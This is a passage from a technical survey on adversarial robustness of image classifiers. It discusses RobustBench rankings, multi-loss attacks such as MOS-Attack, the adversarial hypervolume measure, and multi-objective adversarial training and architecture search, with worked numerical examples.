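Even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack on Xiao's network with 30 restarts instead of one, and robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. Square Attack is a black-box attack and has less information than white-box attacks, so when it does better, the gradients are probably misleading. AutoAttack now prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished.

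### RobustBench and the leading models in 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on defended classifiers. Its l∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for ImageNet. The leaderboard excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, produce random outputs or solve an optimisation problem for every input, because these designs tend to block standard attacks without adding much robustness.

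A fixed test encourages researchers to build defences that suit that test. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, and aims to list the lowest robust accuracy found for each model. Which model ranks first currently depends on whether the ranking uses this figure or accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks the models by AutoAttack, and MeanSparse, which modifies a network's internal features after training, comes first on all three datasets. The tables that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues publish with the *RobustBench* software give lower figures for the same models. These appear to be the lowest known accuracies, since they match that column of the leaderboard for models where both are available.

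| Dataset | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, best known | Leader by best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 62.12% | 58.92% | 59.68% |

Ranked by the lower figures, MeanSparse is second on both CIFAR datasets and third on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 leader is a WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks this model first. The record has risen by about seven points since March 2021, when it was 66.56%. According to Bunzel, the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the list may lack stronger recent defences. The figures are also upper bounds, so they may still be too high.

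A classifier's maker also wants high accuracy on clean images. Of the 76 CIFAR-10 models in the software's tables, only three are not dominated by another model on clean and robust accuracy. Bartoldson's network has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The other two each mix an accurate network with a robust one, and they score 95.19% and 69.71%, and 95.23% and 68.06%. A ranking by robust accuracy alone puts these mixtures sixth and eighth.

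### MOS-Attack: eight losses as eight goals

An attack that fails on an image with one loss may succeed with another. AutoAttack uses its losses one after another, while *MOS-Attack* optimises eight at once, at a fixed perturbation budget. The eight losses are cross-entropy, the margin between logits, DLR, a modified cross-entropy, and four formulas that earlier researchers found by automatic search.

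The attack does not look for one perturbation per trade-off, which could take many. It optimises a small set of K perturbations together, with K below the number of losses. Each loss counts at the highest value that any member of the set reaches, and the attack raises the lowest of these values:

maximise over δ₁, …, δ_K: the minimum over losses i of ( the maximum over k of fᵢ(δₖ) )

Suppose one perturbation scores (5, 1, 4) on three losses and another scores (2, 6, 3). The best values for the three losses are 5, 6 and 4, and the pair's score is the lowest of these, 4. Alone, the perturbations would score 1 and 2. A set can therefore score well even if each perturbation in it does well on only some of the losses.

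The minimum and maximum have kinks, like the Tchebycheff rule in the second section, and the attack smooths them in the same way:

−μ · ln Σᵢ ( Σₖ exp( fᵢ(δₖ) / μ ) )⁻¹

With μ = 1, the pair scores 3.80 instead of 4. APGD then optimises the whole set for 50 steps, projecting each perturbation back to the budget separately. The extra losses add little computation, because most of the work in each gradient is the pass through the network, which all eight losses share.

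The published formula weights the losses equally and does not rescale them, which seems questionable. While the classifier still predicts the correct label, DLR is at most zero and cross-entropy is never negative, so cross-entropy cannot be the lowest loss and influences the search only through the smoothing.

The tests covered 17 defended models from RobustBench, 12 for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. These results are for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. The model mislabels 7.56% of the images even without an attack, and the success rates include those images.

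| Attack | Gradient steps per image | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy, five restarts | 250 | 29.91% |
| ACG, a rival optimiser, on the logit margin, five restarts | 500 | 31.92% |
| Eight separate APGD attacks, one per loss | 400 | 32.44% |
| MOS-Attack, one perturbation | 50 | 32.25% |
| MOS-Attack, five perturbations | 250 | 32.49% |
| Eight separate APGD attacks, five restarts each | 2,000 | 32.67% |

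Across the 17 models, MOS-Attack with five perturbations gained between 1.9 and 3.8 percentage points over cross-entropy alone. Compared with eight separate attacks, it did better on ten models and worse on seven, never by more than 0.2 points, but it needs less computation. A single perturbation gets most of the benefit in 50 steps.

*MOS-Attack* does not compare its results with AutoAttack's, but the RobustBench leaderboard makes the comparison possible. On one network, MOS-Attack's success rate of 32.49% leaves a robust accuracy of 67.51%, while RobustBench lists 67.31%. The RobustBench figure is lower for all 17 models, by 0.1 to 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.1 to 0.9 points on ImageNet, where the test images may differ. MOS-Attack is therefore a fast approximation to the standard test but does not replace it. With five perturbations, it uses about an eighth of AutoAttack's maximum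 number of gradient steps and none of its 5,000 queries.

The eight losses hardly conflict. The study rescaled them and counted a perturbation as serving a loss if it reached at least 75% of the set's best value. On CIFAR-10, 61.3% of the useful perturbations served all eight losses, and on ImageNet 57.8% did. This explains why one perturbation does almost as well as five. Keeping the perturbation small, by contrast, conflicts with attack success on nearly every image.

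The choice of losses matters more than their number. A version with three of the searched losses reached 33.07% on a large WideResNet-70-16, compared with 33.10% for all eight losses. A version with cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses reached only 30.43%, slightly below the 30.72% APGD reached with cross-entropy alone and five restarts. ACG reached 32.41% on this network with the margin loss alone. On every model, the strongest of the eight separate attacks used one of the four searched losses.

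### Searching for the best combination of attacks

Testers must trade off a low upper bound on robustness against a short running time. *A Multi-objective Memetic Algorithm for Auto Adversarial Attack Optimization Design* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2022) uses an evolutionary search to minimise both. Each candidate is a sequence of up to four attacks. For each attack, the search chooses the type, loss, budget, number of steps, and whether to start from the clean image or the result of an earlier attack.

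Testing every sequence on thousands of images would take too long, so the search starts with 36 images. It sorts the images by cross-entropy loss and picks them at even intervals to get a mix of easy and hard cases. NSGA-II runs for 20 generations with 40 sequences, and a local search tries small changes to the good ones. The final stage tests a few of the best sequences on the full set of images and refines the one that performs best.

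The first defence in their tests was an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The search found an attack sequence that left 50.6% of 500 CIFAR-10 images correctly labelled after 10 minutes. AutoAttack left 50.8%, one more image, after 91 minutes. On seven of eight CIFAR-10 defences at an l∞ budget of 0.031, the sequence found for each defence ran 5 to 12 times faster than AutoAttack and left equal or lower robust accuracy. On the eighth, it took slightly longer and lowered robust accuracy from 6% to 1.8%. These times exclude the search.

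A user may not have to repeat the search for every model, because the sequence found for the ResNet-50 was never more than 0.2 points worse than AutoAttack on the other seven defences. That sequence has only two parts, 100 steps of an attack that aims at several wrong classes and then one step of FGSM. Much of the time saved probably comes from leaving out attacks that rarely succeed where the others fail on these models. But leaving out Square Attack would be a mistake on a defence with misleading gradients, such as Xiao's.

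Small differences in these results are unreliable. For one defence, Sun and colleagues report robust accuracy under their attack as 56.4% in one table and 57.0% in another. They also pick the sequence with the lowest robust accuracy and use time only to break ties, so they leave the rest of the front unused, much as in the attacks on single images.

In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) use a greedy search rather than a Pareto search. At each stage, they make the addition that brings the largest improvement per extra step, an idea Scionis and colleagues later applied to minimum-norm attacks. Without further tuning, the resulting ensembles matched or beat existing ones on 44 of 45 leading RobustBench defences, and on 29 they found a lower robust accuracy than any found before. These results suggest that a greedy search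 with a single score is at least as well supported as an evolutionary search with two objectives.

### The adversarial frontier and its area

Each of these tests uses a single perturbation budget, but two classifiers with the same robust accuracy at 8/255 may have quite different robust accuracy at 4/255. Guo and colleagues therefore measure the whole trade-off between perturbation size and margin. For each image, they take the Pareto front described in the first section, count negative margins as zero, and call the result the adversarial frontier.

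The adversarial hypervolume is the area under this frontier from zero to the largest budget. In multi-objective optimisation, a hypervolume usually measures the region that a frontier dominates, so a larger value means better solutions. Guo and colleagues instead measure the region between the frontier and the point (0, 0). No attacker can reach that region, so a larger area means a more robust classifier.

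Take two invented classifiers and one image:

| Budget (in 1/255) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, classifier J | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 4.1 |
| Margin, classifier K | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.6 |

Joining the points with straight lines divides the area under each curve into trapezoids. The area for J is 2 × (0.9/2 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0/2) = 4.1, and the same calculation gives 2.6 for K. Both classifiers are right at 6/255 and have lost their margin at 8/255, so their robust accuracy is the same at the tested budgets. Their areas differ because J stays more confident at the smaller budgets.

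Guo and colleagues use rectangles instead of trapezoids. They run 20 steps of APGD at each of their ten budgets, multiply the width of each interval by the margin at its right-hand end, and add up the results. For the two classifiers above, this gives areas of 3.2 and 2.0. They also rescale the budget axis to run from 0 to 1, which turns the area into an average margin, here 0.40 and 0.25. A model's score is the mean of this margin over all test images.

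The true frontier never rises, so the rectangles can only underestimate its area. If the frontier's steepest slope is L₀ and there are N rectangles, the error is at most

ε² · L₀ / N

Doubling the number of budgets therefore halves the bound. For J, the steepest slope between the measured points is 0.2, so the bound is 64 × 0.2 / 4 = 3.2, which a slightly more careful calculation halves to 1.6. The actual gap to the straight-line area is 0.9. In an experiment on one model, the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N and was negligible beyond ten budgets. The experiment used the result for 20 budgets in place of the true area.

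This result assumes that the attack finds the lowest margin at every budget, so adding budgets cannot make up for a weak attack.

### What the rankings show

Guo and colleagues write that the area and robust accuracy generally agree. They do agree that adversarially trained classifiers are far more robust than ordinary ones. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, an undefended network had a robust accuracy of 0% and an area of 0.061, while nine defended networks had areas between 0.364 and 0.499. Among the defended networks, however, the rankings are almost unrelated. These are five of the nine, named after the lead authors of the defences:

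| Network | Robust accuracy | Rank of nine | Area | Rank of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, WideResNet-28-10 | 72.35% | 1 | 0.429 | 7 |
| Rebuffi, WideResNet-70-16 | 66.04% | 2 | 0.440 | 5 |
| Sehwag, WideResNet-34-10 | 61.77% | 6 | 0.499 | 1 |
| Rade, ResNet-18 | 57.71% | 7 | 0.364 | 9 |
| Guo, ResNet-18 | 54.70% | 9 | 0.462 | 4 |

The rank correlation between robust accuracy and the area over all nine networks is 0.03. The last network, which Guo and colleagues trained with their own hypervolume-based method, has the lowest robust accuracy but the fourth-largest area. The area therefore measures something that robust accuracy does not, as well as separating networks with nearly equal robust accuracy.

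The attack was also fairly weak. For Wang's network it left 72.35% of images correctly labelled, five points more than RobustBench lists. On ImageNet the gap is much larger:

| ImageNet network, budget 4/255 | Robust accuracy, Guo and colleagues | Robust accuracy, RobustBench | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 26.98% | 0.00% | 0.309 |
| ResNet-50, Wong | 49.55% | 26.24% | 0.310 |
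| ResNet-50, Salman | 60.61% | 34.96% | 0.372 |
| ResNet-18, Salman | 49.00% | 25.32% | 0.242 |

An undefended ResNet-50 should not keep 27% of its labels at this budget, so something in the set-up probably went wrong. The undefended network also ranks above a defended ResNet-18 by area, so the ImageNet areas are too unreliable for ranking models.

Guo and colleagues also recommend the area for comparing weak defences, whose robust accuracies are all close to zero. They tested three that process the image before it reaches an undefended network. JPEG compression raised robust accuracy from 0% to 3.19% at 8/255 but lowered the area from 0.061 to 0.0001. Feature squeezing and spatial smoothing also raised the accuracy and lowered the area. Guo and colleagues conclude that such processing resists small perturbations, but this is hard to reconcile with areas smaller than the undefended network's.

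### More confidence without more robustness

The area depends on the classifier's confidence, which its developer can change without changing any label. Suppose K from the example has only two classes. Doubling all its logits changes no decision on any image, perturbed or not. The perturbation that minimises the margin also stays the same, because with two classes a smaller gap between the logits always means a smaller margin. But a margin of m becomes 2m / (1 + m²).

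| Budget (in 1/255) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 4.1 |
| K | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 2.6 |
| K with doubled logits | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0 | 4.4 |

K now beats J, although an attacker needs exactly the same perturbations as before. A ranking by area can therefore reward overconfidence.

Guo and colleagues encountered this problem when they left artificially generated images out of their training data. Robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 54.70% to 40.84%, but the area rose from 0.462 to 0.563. They suspect overconfidence is the cause and recommend reporting both measures.

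Classifiers also differ greatly in confidence. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues measured calibration error, the typical gap between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. It was 4% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, averaged 21% for those trained to resist l∞ perturbations, and reached 70% for one of them. Most of the robust networks were underconfident, so the area is likely to understate their robustness. Dividing each network's logits by a constant chosen on clean images removed much of the difference in calibration, so doing this before measuring the area would make comparisons fairer.

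The area may still be informative where people act on the confidence itself. If a system sends every prediction with a margin below 0.5 to a human, J handles the example image without human review up to a budget of about 4.5/255, while K does so only up to 2/255. Even then, the user would want calibrated confidences first.

### Accuracy at every budget

Plotting robust accuracy against the budget avoids the problem, because the curve depends only on labels. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* uses such curves to compare 15 attacks and 16 defences. A minimum-norm attack produces the whole curve in a single run. AttackBench scores attacks by the area under this curve, as described in the second section.

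Suppose two classifiers label four test images correctly, and these are the smallest perturbations that fool them, in units of 1/255:

| Classifier | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Robust accuracy at 5/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Area up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 50% | 50% | 5.5 |
| W | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 100% | 0% | 6.75 |

A leaderboard at 8/255 would put V first, and one at 5/255 would put W first. W also ranks first by the area under the accuracy curve, which is the average smallest perturbation that fools the classifier, with values above 8/255 counted as 8/255. Neither classifier is more accurate at every budget, so the ranking depends on the choice of measure, which readers can see from the full curves but not from a single number.

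The area under the accuracy curve is closely related to the hypervolume. Multiplying a classifier's logits by an ever larger constant moves every positive margin towards 1 and leaves every other margin at zero, so the hypervolume approaches this area. The hypervolumes for J and K would both approach the budget at which the label flips, between 6/255 and 8/255. Guo and colleagues present the hypervolume's dependence on confidence as information that accuracy leaves out. For comparing robustness, it is better to report that information separately, since multiplying the logits by a constant can change it.

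Accuracy curves still give only an upper bound on robust accuracy at each budget. The attack also needs a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, or the problem with cross-entropy returns. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* also plots accuracy against attack strength, such as the number of steps. If accuracy is still falling at the end of the run, a longer attack would find more failures. A flat curve is weaker evidence that the bound is tight, because Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size often levels off early at a loss well below what APGD reaches.

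## Does training on these examples make classifiers more robust?

Adversarial training makes classifiers much more robust, as the comparisons of defended and undefended networks in the previous section showed. It is less clear whether using multi-objective methods to choose the training examples, or to weigh one kind of attack against another, adds much to this robustness.

### The min-max problem

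Ordinary training lowers the loss on clean images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

minimise over θ: the average over training images of ( the maximum over permitted δ of L(θ; x + δ, y) )

Here θ is the network's parameters and y is the true label. The inner maximum is an attack and the outer minimum is training, so the procedure alternates between attacking the network and training it.

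1. Take a batch of training images and run PGD on them against the current network.
2. Compute the loss on the altered images, keeping their original labels.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower that loss, then move on to the next batch.

Adversarial training has to rerun the attack at every update because the network keeps changing. With ten PGD steps, each update needs eleven gradient computations instead of one. Liu and Jin (2021) put the training time for CIFAR-10 at about 80 hours in *Multi-objective Search of Robust Neural Architectures against Multiple Types of Adversarial Attacks*.

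Making a classifier more robust usually reduces its clean accuracy somewhat, and an invented example shows why. Suppose a faint texture has a value of +0.02 or −0.02 and indicates the right label in 99% of images, while a coarse shape has a value of +0.5 or −0.5 and indicates the right label in 90%. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, an attacker can reverse the sign of the texture but not of the shape. A network that relies on the texture therefore has 99% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while one that relies on the shape has 90% for both.

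TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, is the standard way to put the two goals into a weighted sum:

L(x, y) + β · ( the maximum over permitted δ of KL( p(x), p(x + δ) ) )

The first term is the loss on the clean image. The second compares the network's probabilities before and after the attack, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ), which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. For the cat picture in the first section, the probabilities changed from (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) to (0.354, 0.528, 0.118). The clean loss is 0.41 and the divergence is 0.21, so the total is 0.61 with β = 1 and 1.65 with β = 6. A higher β trains the network to keep its predictions more stable, even if clean accuracy falls somewhat. Each value of β gives one compromise and requires a new training run.

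### Training an ensemble with TA-MOO

An ensemble of networks can be trained on examples that target its combined output or each member separately. Bui and colleagues compared these options in 2023 on two CIFAR-10 ensembles, one made up of three MobileNets and the other of a ResNet18, a MobileNet and an EfficientNet. TA-MOO again gives more weight to members that the current image does not yet fool.

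| Training examples from | MobileNets, clean | MobileNets, robust | Mixed, clean | Mixed, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 80.43% | 32.78% | 86.52% | 37.36% |
| Min-max | 79.01% | 37.28% | 83.16% | 40.40% |
| Multiple gradient descent | 79.38% | 33.04% | 82.04% | 37.48% |
| TA-MOO | 79.22% | 38.22% | 82.59% | 41.32% |

On the MobileNets, TA-MOO gains 5.4 points of robust accuracy over standard training and loses 1.2 points of clean accuracy. On the mixed ensemble it gains 4.0 points and loses 3.9, so neither method is better on both measures. Plain multiple gradient descent barely improves on standard training, so giving each member its own loss is not enough, and the weights on those losses matter too. Min-max already provides most of the gain, and TA-MOO beats it by only 0.9 points in both ensembles. Bui and colleagues report one figure per method, without repeated training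 runs, so some of that lead may be due to chance. They also did not train with equal weights on the separate losses, which would have been the simplest control.

All the robust accuracies were measured with 20-step PGD, and the training used ten-step PGD. A stronger test would probably lower every figure. AutoAttack lowered the result that Mądry and colleagues had reported for their network by three points, more than three times TA-MOO's lead over min-max. The ranking would stay the same if all the ensembles lost about the same amount, but it could change if one ensemble's gradients misled PGD. The gains over standard training are larger, so a stronger test is somewhat less likely to erase them. A thorough test would also attack the ensembles with TA-MOO itself.

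In the same study, Bui and colleagues trained a single ResNet18 as a victim for their attacks. It had a clean accuracy of 86.47% and a robust accuracy of 42.14%, both higher than those of the mixed TA-MOO ensemble, which includes a ResNet18 among its three members. The comparison is not fair, because the single network was trained for 200 rounds instead of 100, with 20 PGD steps instead of 10. But it suggests that the training schedule can matter as much as the weighting rule.

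### Training across many budgets

Guo and colleagues designed a training method to go with the adversarial hypervolume, their measure of robustness across all budgets up to a limit. It combines TRADES with a budget that grows as training proceeds:

budget in round t = ε · t / T

where T is the number of rounds. With ε = 8/255 and 100 rounds, the budget is 2/255 in round 25 and 4/255 in round 50. The network also trains on artificial images from a diffusion model. Guo and colleagues describe the method as learning from the whole frontier, but at any one time it uses a single budget, and the smaller ones drop out as training goes on. It is closer to a course of lessons of increasing difficulty than to a joint optimisation of several goals.

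To check for luck, they trained a ResNet-18 with ten random seeds and compared it with two earlier defences of the same design.

| Defence | Robust accuracy, l2 | Hypervolume, l2 | Robust accuracy, l∞ | Hypervolume, l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 76.35% | 0.722 | 55.36% | 0.463 |
| Rade | 76.34% | 0.589 | 57.47% | 0.364 |
| Sehwag | 74.43% | 0.637 | 57.32% | 0.429 |

The new method has the largest hypervolume under both norms. It ties for the best robust accuracy under l2 and is about two points below the best under l∞. Robust accuracy is a more reliable measure of robustness here, because hypervolume also increases with confidence, and it shows no overall advantage for the new method.

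Guo and colleagues then removed one component at a time. Without the rising budget, robust accuracy fell by 2.2 points under l2 and 1.7 under l∞. Removing the artificial images lowered it much more, by 12.5 points under l2 and, as noted above, 13.9 under l∞. The rising budget did not always increase the hypervolume. When the final budget was only 4/255, the hypervolume was 0.589 with a fixed budget and 0.544 with a rising one.

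### Pixel changes against rotations

A network that resists changes to pixel values may still fail when someone rotates the image. In *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, Sun, Li and Lin (2021) compared three attacks: PGD, which changes pixel values; a flow attack, which shifts pixels by small distances in parts of the image; and an attack that rotates, moves or rescales the whole image. Training with more PGD steps made their networks more resistant to the flow attack but generally less resistant to rotation.

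Their method, Pareto adversarial training, minimises a weighted sum of four losses, one for clean images and one for each attack. It recalculates the weights αᵢ for every batch by minimising

the sum over all pairs of losses of ( αᵢLᵢ − αⱼLⱼ )², averaged over recent batches

The weights add up to 1, and the weighted attack losses must add up to a chosen value r. A higher r shifts weight from the clean loss to the attacks. If we ignore r, the rule makes each loss contribute about equally. For example, two attacks with losses of 2 and 1 get weights of 1/3 and 2/3, whereas min-max would put all the weight on the attack with the higher loss.

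The CIFAR-10 scores below are accuracies under each attack, averaged over several strengths.

| Training | PGD | Flow attack | Rotation, shift and scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 0.8% | 9.3% | 57.3% |
| PGD only | 70.2% | 72.3% | 18.9% |
| Worst attack for each image | 52.0% | 85.3% | 40.1% |
| Equal weights | 49.7% | 79.9% | 65.0% |
| Pareto weights (r = 4) | 51.7% | 80.4% | 66.4% |

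Pareto weights outperformed equal weights by an average of 1.3 points. On handwritten digits and Caltech-256 photographs, they had the higher total but did worse than equal weights on one of the three attacks.

The difference was larger when Sun and colleagues doubled the training budget for PGD to 16/255. Clean accuracy was 56.4% with equal weights and 71.7% with Pareto weights and r = 4. Resistance to rotation also rose from 51.4% to 59.7%, while the other two scores fell by less than 1.5 points. However, clean accuracy may have improved simply because Pareto training includes a clean loss, whereas the equal-weights formula in the paper averages only the attack losses. Fixed weights over all four losses would have been a better test of whether adaptive weights help. Sun and colleagues also tried several values of r, while equal weights had no setting to adjust.

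### Several norms in 2025 and 2026

Most leading defences train against a single norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models with several norms and found that robust accuracy under the worst norm was on average 23.5 points lower than under l∞ alone. Models trained for l∞ were usually weakest under l1.

Papers on this problem use "union accuracy" in two senses. In *S2O* (2026), an image counts only if the classifier withstands the attacks in all three norms. *Generalist++* (2025) instead averages the accuracies under l∞ and l2. If a classifier scores 60% under each of two norms, the average is 60%, but it could withstand both attacks on anywhere from 20% to 60% of the images.

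The direct approach is to attack each training image in every norm and keep the strongest result, which multiplies the computation. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses less by drawing one norm at random for each batch. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) try to improve on random selection. They consider 21 attacks, including blur, fog and JPEG artefacts as well as attacks in the three norms. They first took a network trained for l∞ and briefly fine-tuned it on one attack after another. Summed over all pairs of attacks, the change in robust accuracy was negative. Training on norm-limited attacks made the network more robust to most of the others, but training on most of the others made it less robust to norm-limited attacks.

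The CAS method still trains on one attack per step. It rewards each attack for how fast its own loss has been falling and for how the other attacks' losses changed while it was in use. It also adds a bonus of √(2 ln N / n), where N is the total number of draws and n is the number of times that attack was drawn, so rarely used attacks get a larger bonus. After 100 draws, the bonus is 2.15 for an attack drawn twice and 0.68 for one drawn 20 times. Classifiers trained with CAS were more robust overall than those trained with two rival methods that also use one attack at a time, so the comparison is a fairly direct test of the rule for choosing attacks.

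A single network may not be able to hold every kind of robustness at once. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, therefore combine several specialists. They train one network against l1 and another against l∞, with parameters θ₁ and θ₂, and connect them by a curve:

θ(t) = (1 − t)² θ₁ + 2t(1 − t) ω + t² θ₂, for t between 0 and 1

Every t gives a complete network. At t = 0.5, its parameters are a quarter θ₁, half ω and a quarter θ₂. Training adjusts only ω, using a random t for each batch and the strongest attack from the three norms. The resulting networks trade one kind of robustness for another, much like points along a Pareto front. Networks near each end best resist attacks in that end's norm, and resistance to l2 attacks peaks in between.

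Zhang and Wang then pick specialists for clean images and for each norm, and add a router that chooses a specialist for each input at each of the most influential layers. They exclude points on the curve with poor worst-case robustness, because an attacker could steer the router towards a weak specialist. Union accuracy was 2.37 percentage points higher than that of the strongest competing method on CIFAR-100 and 2.13 points higher on ImageNet-100. But the specialists add parameters, so the handling of several norms may not account for the whole gain. *S2O* instead adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights to an existing multi-norm method, and reports the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets.

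### Searching for a robust architecture

Evolutionary search can also choose the network's design. Liu and Jin use NSGA-II to minimise both the error on clean images and the error under attack. Testing every design with five attacks would take too long, so the search picks one attack at random for each design. It then subtracts the average error of 18 standard networks under that attack from the design's error and divides the result by those networks' standard deviation, which puts easy and hard attacks on the same scale. The search tried 1,500 designs, training each briefly on adversarial examples using 10,000 images.

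One comparison search used a single attack, FGSM, and another optimised only for clean accuracy. All the final networks then received the same adversarial training. The table gives their accuracy under seven-step PGD.

| Search | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, best | CIFAR-100, average | CIFAR-100, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five attacks (four networks) | 38.0% | 39.7% | 16.0% | 16.4% |
| FGSM only (three and two networks) | 37.7% | 37.9% | 14.9% | 15.1% |
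| Clean accuracy only (one network) | 37.0% | 37.0% | 14.7% | 14.7% |

Searching with five attacks helped consistently on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the average gain over FGSM was only 0.3 points, and one of the four networks did worse than the network from the accuracy-only search.

Liu and Jin retrained the best CIFAR-10 network with an improved method, for 200 rounds instead of 30. Its accuracy under the same attack rose from 39.7% to 58.6%, a much larger gain than any change of design had achieved. A standard ResNet-18 with the same long training reached 48.5%. Oddly, iterative FGSM left more images correctly labelled than single-step FGSM did on every network, so the iterative attack may not have worked properly. On the new network, 50 steps of PGD lowered accuracy by only one point more than FGSM, compared with seven points on the ResNet-18. Such a small difference can be a sign of misleading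 gradients, which AutoAttack would help to detect.

Geraeinejad, Sinaei and colleagues, in *RoCo-NAS*, asked whether a network design can be robust without adversarial training. Their search minimises clean error, computation, and error on 9,791 adversarial examples made in advance against four other networks. A robust design from this search kept 56.6% accuracy under a deliberately weak PGD attack, while one of similar size from a search without the robustness goal kept 51.0%. Matching the sizes matters because the robustness goal otherwise led to networks up to eight times larger. But the comparison covers only one pair of networks, and the premade examples used in the search measure resistance to transfer attacks, which is easier to achieve than resistance to white-box attacks.

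### Compared with more data and larger networks

The comparisons below come closest to varying one factor at a time. All use CIFAR-10, but the attacks differ, so only the rough sizes of the effects can be compared.

| Change | Gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Architecture search with five attacks instead of one | 0.3 points |
| TA-MOO instead of min-max weights | 0.9 points |
| Pareto instead of equal weights, averaged over three attacks | 1.3 points |
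| Rising instead of fixed budget, l∞ | 1.7 points |
| WideResNet-70-16 instead of WideResNet-28-10, l∞ | 3.7 points |
| Adding artificial images, l∞ | 13.9 points |

The figure for larger networks comes from Guo and colleagues' measurements of two defended models that Rebuffi and colleagues published in 2021. Guo and colleagues also measured a WideResNet-28-10 from 2023, which was trained with images from better diffusion models. It scored ten points higher than the 2021 network of the same design, although other details of the training may also have differed.

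More training data also tends to improve both clean and robust accuracy. In the test by Guo and colleagues, adding artificial images raised clean accuracy from 86.6% to 90.2% and also raised robust accuracy. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) found the same in small experiments with three norms, where increasing the training set to as many as 10,000 images lowered both clean and robust error. Changing the weights often only trades one kind of accuracy for another, as TA-MOO did on the mixed ensemble.

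Few experiments isolate the effect of the multi-objective part, and those that do mostly show gains of one or two points. The comparison of TA-MOO with min-max is the cleanest, because the networks, data and budget stay the same, but it relies on PGD and single training runs. Among the recent methods, CAS comes closest to a controlled test, while the gain in *Robust CurveMoE* includes the effect of extra parameters. The rising budget kept its small advantage when training already used artificial images. Neither Bui and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tried their weighting rules with such images, so the gains from those rules might shrink, or might add to the gains from the images.
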